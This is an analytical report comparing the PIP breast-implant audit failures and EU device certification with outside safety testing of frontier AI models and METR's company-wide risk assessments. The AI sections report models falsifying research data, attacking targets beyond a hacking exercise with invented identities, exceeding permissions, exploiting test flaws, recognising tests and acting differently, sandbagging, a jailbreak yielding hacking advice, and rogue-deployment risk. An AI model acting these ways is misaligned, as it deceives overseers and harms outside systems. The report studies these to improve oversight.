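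Individuals supplied the stronger warnings. A surgeon in Marseille wrote to the agency in November 2008 about poor-quality implants, and again in October 2009 with details of 13 PIP implants that had failed. He received a reply in March 2010. In November 2009, the agency received photographs of containers at PIP that held a raw material other than NuSil.

Two inspectors arrived on 16 March 2010 for a visit PIP had known about for five days. They noticed nothing wrong that day. The next morning they went to the production site without telling the company and found six empty containers that had held industrial silicone. The agency suspended sales on 29 March, and the company closed. French courts later convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

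AFSSAPS and the courts disagreed about whether a surprise visit would have exposed PIP earlier. AFSSAPS saw no obvious reason to think so because the fraud was so elaborate, but it also had to explain its own failure to inspect PIP. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence concluded that a surprise visit would inevitably have exposed the fraud, since staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The events of March 2010 support the court, because the inspectors found the containers during the one part of their visit that PIP did not expect. However, they already had photographs and suspicions, and an auditor without them might have walked past some empty containers.

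### How many women had the implants

About 30,000 women in France had PIP silicone implants when the ban began, according to ANSM (2013), the agency that replaced AFSSAPS. Worldwide estimates vary more. *France vows probe into breast implant failures* (Mainville, 2012) gives 300,000 to 400,000 women in 65 countries, while Sage and colleagues say that the company sold roughly 300,000 implants. If most women had two, that would be closer to 150,000 women.

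The French government advised women to have the implants removed even if they had no symptoms, and more than 18,000 in France had done so by the time Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Laboratory tests found that the gel irritated tissue and varied from batch to batch, but experts did not find that it raised the risk of cancer compared with other implants. In an early group of 501 preventive removals, surgeons found neither a faulty implant nor a complication in 467, so most of these women had surgery because nobody could tell them what their implants contained or how long they would last.

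### What the courts decided about TÜV's duties

PIP was bankrupt, so women sued TÜV. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV's auditors would have found the fraud if they had read PIP's invoices. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to be alert and, if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, take "all the steps necessary" to deal with it. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, though the maker pays for it. Whether patients could claim compensation depended on each country's own law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

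Under this rule, a notified body had to investigate when it saw a warning sign, but it had no general duty to inspect the records where one might appear. The French courts avoided this problem by examining what the auditors had actually done. The German case had started from the finding that TÜV never inspected business records. The French criminal investigation found that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department on visits between 2004 and 2009, so they were already reviewing the records that showed the missing NuSil purchases.

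French judges still took ten years to settle the point:

- In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable.

- In 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it.

- In 2018, the Cour de cassation threw out that decision, as Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reported, and sent the case to Paris.

- In February 2021, the Aix court held TÜV liable in a separate group of claims. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total. It turned away 6,205 others who could not show that they had the certified model.

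- In May 2021, the Paris court also found TÜV at fault, but only for a limited period, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

- In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case. It rejected the ruling that TÜV was responsible for certificates going back to April 2001, because the auditors could not have noticed the missing purchases before their visit in November 2004. A court in Lyon had to reconsider the women's claims on that basis.

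In early 2023 the Aix court awarded larger sums to 13 women, an average of €16,555 each, their lawyers said in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The threat of such payments gives notified bodies a reason to check more carefully. But the judgments came more than a decade after the implants left the market, and courts penalise a body only for missing signs that a court later considers obvious.

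### Unannounced audits under the 2017 regulation

The EU replaced the directive with Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Several of its rules respond to what went wrong at PIP. A notified body must audit each maker of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years, on top of its yearly visits, and must test samples of the product. For the highest-risk devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the maker has bought enough material for the number of devices it has made. If that rule had applied in 2004, TÜV would have had to compare the amount of gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made.

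With one surprise visit every five years, PIP would have faced at least one during its fraud, which lasted more than seven years. A maker that doesn't know the date of a visit also has to keep evidence of fraud hidden every day, which is difficult in a working factory with about 120 employees.

The regulation tightened control over the notified bodies too. Experts from the European Commission and other countries now help assess a body before its own government designates it. An auditor should generally not lead audits of the same maker for more than three years in a row. For some high-risk implants, an independent panel can comment on the clinical evidence, and a notified body that disregards the panel's advice must explain why.

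The maker still chooses and pays the notified body. The maker may not apply to two bodies at once, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. Letting the maker choose and pay is the part of the design that the experiments and market studies on auditors give most reason to distrust, but the EU kept it and relied on supervision to compensate. The EU has since used notified bodies for some AI systems as well.

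### Too few notified bodies

Stricter rules reduced the number of organisations able to apply them. When the regulation took effect, about 20 notified bodies had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old directives, and they had more to check. The European Commission counted 8,120 applications received and 1,990 certificates issued by October 2022. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Doctors warned that hospitals could lose devices that worked well, including some used in heart operations on children.

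The EU postponed the deadlines in March 2023. Makers that had applied in time could keep selling the highest-risk devices and many implants under old certificates until the end of 2027, and most other devices until the end of 2028. This prevented shortages, but patients would continue to receive implants whose design nobody had yet assessed under the stricter rules. The new requirements for monitoring devices already on sale still applied.

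The number of notified bodies had grown to about 50 by 2025, but makers, especially small ones, still complained about cost and delay. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision that would end the five-year limit on certificates and replace full renewals with periodic reviews. Supporters expect this to free assessors for new devices. But the current limit means a notified body has to recheck the whole file, and periodic reviews will be a good substitute only if they are equally thorough.

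Outsiders can now see more certification decisions. Since May 2026, makers and notified bodies have had to register new devices and certificates in a partly public European database. A surgeon with doubts about an implant can look up who certified it, but cannot read the auditors' full report there.

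## Tests of AI models by outside evaluators before release

The developer of a frontier AI model mostly decides whether outsiders test the model before release, who they are and how long they get. A European implant maker can also choose who certifies its product, but it can't sell the product without a certificate. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic and Google do the same. The results usually appear in a system card, a document that the developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests.

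### Who tests frontier models

| Organisation | Type | Main subject of its tests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | How well models complete long tasks without human help |
| Apollo Research | Private research organisation | Deception, sabotage and hidden pursuit of goals |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Knowledge and skills that could help someone cause a biological catastrophe |
| Irregular | Security company | Hacking |
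| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government body | Hacking, safeguards and harmful behaviour, among others |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government body | National security risks |

AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers.

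Neither government body relies on developers' fees, and some private testers refuse payment. But all these testers need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so even an unpaid tester can lose future work by displeasing the company. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said of developers in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that testers "have to stay on their good side".

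### How outsiders tested GPT-6 Astra

The outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, show how such testing usually works. It begins with a contract, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's general terms and quotes from its agreements. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement so that OpenAI can share confidential information with them. OpenAI offers all testers compensation, either money or free use of its models, which never depends on the result.

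Testers have less freedom to publish. Under the sample clauses, whatever a tester learns from an unreleased model, including the tester's own findings, is confidential, and the tester needs OpenAI's written approval to publish it. One clause lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if it relies on the public version of the model. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, which is reasonable, but the reviewers may also consider the company's reputation. In its report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which was not true of any other report on METR's website.

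According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days to test Astra. For two of those days, it had fast access to a nearly final version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo put the model in six simulated situations that offered chances to deceive or sabotage. In one, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

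Apollo could detect such a rare behaviour only because it ran the task so many times. With time for only 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification from a model that falsifies data in 0.17% of runs.

AISI designed a new test for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source projects, which accept code from the public. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs, Astra invented identities to get malicious code accepted into a simulated project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

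In its test closest to AISI's, OpenAI placed a decoy server beside a hacking exercise to see whether a model would attack it without permission. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0.0% for Astra. That result alone would suggest that Astra stayed within the limits of a hacking exercise, but AISI got a different result by changing the situation. OpenAI did know that Astra sometimes exceeded its permissions, because its monitor had flagged 34 serious cases in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks.

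OpenAI published these findings in the system card on the day it released the model. The card included the attacks that AISI had seen and Apollo's warning that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence about Astra either way. Six days later, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests. So a developer that controls publication may still report unwelcome results, but readers have to trust that its summary leaves out nothing important.

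### Confirmation, independent methods and expertise

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, which are frontier AI companies, use outside testers to confirm the developer's own tests, apply different methods and supply expertise the developer lacks. These three uses provide different amounts of independent evidence.

An outsider can confirm a developer's test by repeating it, reviewing its design or checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. OpenAI had outsiders review the design of its tests for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiments, so reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, and published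 which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Reviewers can find bad reasoning this way, but they can miss errors that appear only when somebody runs the test. The FAA's engineers had a similar problem when they relied on Boeing's documents.

Testers who apply their own methods can find hazards that the developer did not think to look for, as AISI did with Astra. They can also try to break a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's experts found a single form of attack that got GPT-5.5 to give prohibited hacking advice across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Independent methods can also support a developer's conclusion. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and reported that METR's tests were consistent with this.

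Outside experts can also help a developer build its own tests. OpenAI invited specialists to try biological scenarios on GPT-5 and score how much its answers would help a novice compared with an expert. OpenAI also runs a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio. The Forum acknowledges that such work serves more to extend the developer's own capacity than to check safety claims. It should therefore count for less as independent evidence, since the company may run and interpret the test by itself even when experts wrote excellent questions for it. In all of these cases, a developer can truthfully say it worked with outside experts, so a reader needs to know what the experts did.

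### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. White-box access also reveals the model's internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes many levels of access between the two. The table lists the main ones, along with the information a company can share.

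| Access | What a tester can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface after release | How the product behaves for customers | What it could do without its safeguards, and any danger before release |
| Interface to an early version | Some dangerous abilities, in time to affect the release | Whether a failure comes from the model or from the tester's approach |
| Version without refusal training | Whether the model lacks an ability or only declines to use it | How well the safeguards on the released version work |
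| Reasoning traces | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it suspected a test | Influences that the model does not write down |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on the tester's data | Abilities and habits that ordinary prompts do not bring out | Whether better training would bring out more |
| Internals | Signs of deception or test recognition that are absent from the written reasoning | Whether the tester has interpreted the signals correctly |
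| Company information | What the developer tested, and whether its results support its claims | Whether the information is complete |

A capable model can look harmless if it refuses to answer virology questions, even though it may know the answers. SecureBio therefore excluded refusals when it scored Astra on its virology test. Astra scored 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. SecureBio also tested a version of Astra without refusal training by having it reproduce biological AI models from published papers. Its reproductions reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for those by GPT-5.6 Sol.

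Some kinds of access save testers time. A tester who can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate how likely a short answer is without asking the same question hundreds of times. But Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't always replace another. Without access to the model's internals, a tester may fail to find a hidden trigger for bad behaviour even with all the training data.

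Charnock and colleagues also propose three access levels, partly to define the "appropriate" access that the EU asks developers to provide.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Early versions, with and without refusal training; reasoning traces; the option to turn off safety filters | Basic facts about training and internal tests; details of the safety measures | At least 20 working days | Small updates and low-risk models |
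| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning and the probabilities of possible outputs | AL1, plus deployment settings and detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 working days | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to activations (the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer) and to the safety filters | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | Very large advances, or releases that depend on the test results |

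They think developers could already provide AL2 without serious security risks. As of January 2026, however, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with white-box access, so the evidence that such access reveals more comes mainly from models with public weights.

Astra's testers had much of the model access specified in AL1. SecureBio used a version without refusal training, and Apollo could read the model's reasoning. But Apollo had only three days, while AL1 requires 20 working days. Readers would therefore learn little about how thorough these tests were from a label such as "black-box testing".

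### How long testers get

The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published testing times for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked the results. The table combines some of these times with the figure for Astra from OpenAI's system card.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access from seven days before release |
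| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | Three days |

These figures do not prove that testing times are shrinking, because they cover different testers doing different work and many developers never publish the times. Short tests are also not new, since METR had only seven days with a version of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. But some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they may not be able to use all the time they are given.

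Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had received a first version 12 days before the release and expected to need significant time to develop its experiments. Declining was more useful to readers than a hurried assessment because it showed that the question was still open.

Short tests tend to understate what a model can do because the tester needs time to connect the model to suitable tools, fix faults in the test and try different instructions. A model may therefore fail a test only because the tester stopped too early. In one set of AISI's hacking tests, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit.

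The Astra tests may show the same effect. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. When OpenAI's staff let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two sets of tests used different targets, so resources may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who saw only Irregular's results would have underestimated the model.

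Rushed testing can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.4's time horizon first appeared to be about 13 hours. People then reviewed its successes and found that some came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

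### OpenAI's advice on reading test results

OpenAI used the GPT-5.4 example in its May 2026 playbook to argue that a score means little unless the tester explains how they produced it. Modern models often work through a "harness", software that gives them tools, tracks their progress and lets them retry failed steps. The same model may complete a long task with one harness and fail with another.

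OpenAI therefore recommends that testers choose the harness according to the claim they want to support:

- To find out what a model can do, use the strongest realistic harness and a generous budget. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, report the score as a minimum.

- To compare models, keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses. This makes the comparison fair but may understate what each model can do.

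- To test safeguards, match the skill and resources of the attacker they are supposed to stop.

OpenAI wants testers to check for problems that distort scores. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse to answer, have seen the questions during training, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A task may also be impossible because a file is missing. The company recommends that reports describe these checks along with the model version, tools, safeguards and budget.

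This advice is sound, and it would help readers judge the company's own tests as well as those by outsiders. But most of it concerns what testers should do. It sets no minimum testing time, although testers need time to design a strong harness and review suspicious successes, and the developer decides how much they get. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, where a model's ability to recognise a test causes the most trouble.

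### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but an AI model's general ability to reason about its situation can be enough for it to notice that a task looks artificial. This evaluation awareness matters if the model then behaves differently.

Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting was 27.7%. But such rates depend heavily on the test. When Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, 52% of samples contained moderate or stronger signs of awareness, while none did in the comparison condition. GPT-5.5 still answered the questions correctly, so Apollo found little evidence that it underperformed.

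A model may also recognise a test without writing it down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which found written signs of awareness in 0.8% of cases and internal signs without written ones in 6.5%. A tester who could read only the model's written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Experiments on OpenAI's o3 provide better evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. When Apollo and OpenAI removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic reduced the internal signals associated with test awareness in two of its models and also found some increase in misbehaviour. On this evidence, an ordinary test can make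 a model look safer than it is.

Awareness could also push the result the other way. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking exercise might be a simulation, and it sometimes pointed out real inaccuracies in it. If it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly worked out that they were fake, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the system card. But a model can also be wrong about what is simulated. In earlier incidents, other developers' models had described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their permissions.

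Apollo Research, writing with the auditing institute AVERI, concludes that outside testers need more than black-box access. It recommends giving them the model's reasoning traces and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a developer can suppress the internal signals associated with being tested, it should let outside testers do the same. The report also recommends that outside testers generally get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the outside testers don't need it.

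Apollo's work depends on access, so it has an interest in this conclusion. White-box methods are also fallible, because a signal that seems to represent "this is a test" may partly represent something else, and suppressing it could change behaviour for other reasons. But the recommendation for equal access is hard to dismiss, because it covers only methods that a developer already trusts enough to use itself. Without them, outsiders cannot check some of the developer's most important safety claims.

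### Why companies limit access

Developers worry that a tester could leak or steal a model's weights or trade secrets. Losing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be most serious because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Less complete access can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that detailed output probabilities can expose parts of a model's design, and that a firm testing several developers' models could carry knowledge from one developer to another.

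Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They held three workshops in late 2025, drew on 39 experts in all and produced a matrix of severity ratings, part of which appears below. "None given" means they assigned no rating.

| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
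| Send inputs and read outputs | Medium | None given | High | Low |
| Read internals | High | None given | Medium | High |
| Change internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | None given | Medium | Low | High |

Every kind of access in the matrix carries some risk, including ordinary black-box testing. Changing a model's internals has the largest number of high ratings, which suggests that developers should treat it differently from reading them. The category for reading internals is broad, covering both weights and activations. A stolen copy of the weights is a working model, unlike a record of the activations from a few thousand test questions. The high theft rating therefore gives a developer a stronger reason to withhold the weights than to withhold the activations that Apollo wants.

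Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The ratings come from expert judgement, not from a count of incidents at evaluators, and some of the threats are theoretical. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project, but evaluators also took part in the workshops.

Testing can also harm people outside the company. In 2026 Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside partner, that had left the test systems connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The incidents were rare, three in 141,006 runs, but they show that working with an outside partner can create confusion about who must keep a test contained.

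Longer tests may also delay a release, and the developer's staff have to supervise them. The model may change during testing, so that the outside evaluators end up testing a different version from the one customers get. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that testing should take place during training, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before any release. Testing earlier would also reduce the time pressure before release, though evaluators would still need to check that their findings apply to the finished model.

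### Protecting both sides' secrets

Testers also need to keep their questions secret from developers. If a developer sees the questions, its next model may learn the answers in training, and a high score will then prove little. OpenAI has agreed in some cases not to keep the data from outside tests, but the tester has to trust OpenAI to honor that agreement.

Several proposals would reduce the need for trust. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers take specific measurements through an interface. Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that processes data without showing it to the machine's operator. In principle, the developer could load its model and the tester its questions, and both would see only the results they had agreed to release. A more ambitious proposal is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about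 its model or data mathematically without revealing the model or data.

These tools are not yet ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say the tools need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate, and that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. In the meantime, developers can borrow simpler methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a tester does, and guarded rooms for reading sensitive documents. Hurel and colleagues add that testers should prove their own security before they get access and destroy confidential data afterwards.

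## METR's 2026 risk assessment inside four AI companies

Developers use their newest models for programming and research before releasing them, so a pre-release test comes too late to catch harm that a model does inside the company. In January 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures how well models complete long tasks, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies should publish policies for managing the risks of using models internally, including unreleased ones.

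In a company-wide assessment, outsiders examine the released and unreleased models a company is using on particular dates, the work its staff give those models, and the systems that monitor them. They can repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of the company's release schedule. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this much more promising than judging a single model at its release as a way to assess misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

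METR began by reviewing risk reports, documents in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its own models is low.

### The review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic's first such report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or the training data of later models. Anthropic considered this risk very low but not negligible. METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 and finished its review on 28 October.

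According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the report's full text, a critique by one of its internal teams and sample data from its safety tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no training had quietly weakened the abilities METR was judging.

Anthropic first answered one of these questions by saying that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses points for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down but still act on it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

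METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests could miss bad habits simple enough for Opus 4 to act on without written reasoning. METR thought the model was unlikely to have such habits, partly because its abilities were limited. METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three as Anthropic revised its report.

METR had few ways to check what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had done only one interview by the time it finished the review. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had put into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A review like this can find weak arguments and honest mistakes, but would probably miss careful deception.

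### The survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe this way was very low. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

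METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so even a unanimous result could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called Anthropic's summary inaccurate and expected the company to correct it.

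METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could replace researchers, and that Anthropic's argument ignored this possibility.

Despite these faults, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A certificate marked only "low risk" would not have shown that Anthropic's conclusion could be true without being well supported.

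Anthropic did not veto the review, though it had the power to, and it removed nothing from the text. But the review took about two months, and the risk report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR published, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither document covered.

### How METR assessed four companies

Anthropic had chosen the subject of both reports and written the argument for METR to criticise. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question itself and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It worked as follows:

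1. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed each company's most capable internal models and could read their unedited reasoning.

2. Each company also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

3. METR wrote a private report for each company.

4. The company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.

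5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve or block the report.

METR assessed whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. The evidence included information from the companies, six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended tasks and records of past incidents, some of which companies had reported to METR privately. In a separate project, a METR researcher had also spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring systems from inside the company.

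METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. It expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months as models improved, which is a good reason to repeat the assessment.

### What METR's terms kept from readers

METR published a frank list of the compromises it had made. Each one leaves readers with something they cannot find out.

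| Compromise | What readers cannot tell |
|---|---|
| A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information | Whether another company took part and then left |
| METR noted redactions (removals of non-public material) only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions | How much supporting detail the companies removed |
| METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment | How many there were, and which companies they concerned |
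| METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies | Which company had the weakest safeguards |

METR said its work depends on good relations with the companies. This was one reason it offered silent withdrawal, and it also made METR slower to contest redactions. METR still stood by its claims and conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for trusting METR's conclusions. METR saw the redacted details before reaching them, so the redactions limited only what readers could check. Leaving out a claim that is both doubtful and unimportant is normal editing. No company could rewrite the overall judgement, as companies could in METR's earlier work.

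But the people who decided whether a redaction mattered also needed the companies to let them back in. One reader commented on METR's online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The car inspectors in Chile became more lenient once drivers could easily go elsewhere. An AI company has even more freedom than those drivers because it can decline to be assessed at all.

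The option to withdraw silently had a similar effect. A company that disliked its private report could have left, and the public would have read about the others without learning why it was missing. None of the four named companies left, but METR knew throughout that pressing a company too hard might lead it to withdraw.

These pressures cast more doubt on METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust than on its finding that they could plausibly start a small one. Companies have little reason to hide evidence that their safeguards work, so anything they withheld from METR would probably have made the risk look greater. Such evidence would not undermine the second finding, but the first depends on the companies having shown METR the evidence that mattered and on METR having weighed it correctly.

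In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues for a stricter standard. Readers should have to trust only that an evaluator is not lying, and the evaluator should publish enough evidence for them to judge difficult scientific questions themselves. This would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make full openness impossible, but thinks METR came fairly close in its inquiry into an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. By this standard, METR's assurance that it stands by the Frontier Risk Report is not enough, because readers cannot see what the report left out.

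Crash ratings show buyers which cars did badly, but METR's report describes the four companies together without comparing them, which puts little pressure on the worst. But a ranking might have persuaded the worst to stay away, and METR says the four gave it more direct access to non-public information than companies had given in earlier outside evaluations. METR described the exercise as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future.

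### Who pays for METR's work

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Foundations and individual donors provide most of its money, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from advising the EU's AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

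METR accepts free use of the companies' models, in an amount it describes as significant, for its evaluations and its own research and engineering. It could probably afford to pay for much of this itself. But it cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records, so it depends on the companies it assesses for that access and is only partly independent of them.

Donations could bias METR in the other direction. METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI, and donors who share this fear may give more readily when METR finds danger. Its reviews are some evidence against this bias, since it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, once after finding the company's evidence inadequate.

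### The second exercise, August to October 2026

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company process in late 2026. Instead, on 5 November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the development of new models at one company, Anthropic. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking the possibility of such a speedup.

| | February to March | August to October |
|---|---|---|
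| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment and keep it running? | How much faster is AI progress, and how much of the increase is due to AI? |
| What METR could say about redactions | It noted those it judged highly relevant | It could disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether its findings depended on them |
| Effect of redactions | No important evidence missing except where noted | Most of the most informative evidence missing |

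METR's staff had much closer access this time. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data such as computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as "employee-like access". The company says it granted this access so that outsiders could examine, on the public's behalf, evidence about risk that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

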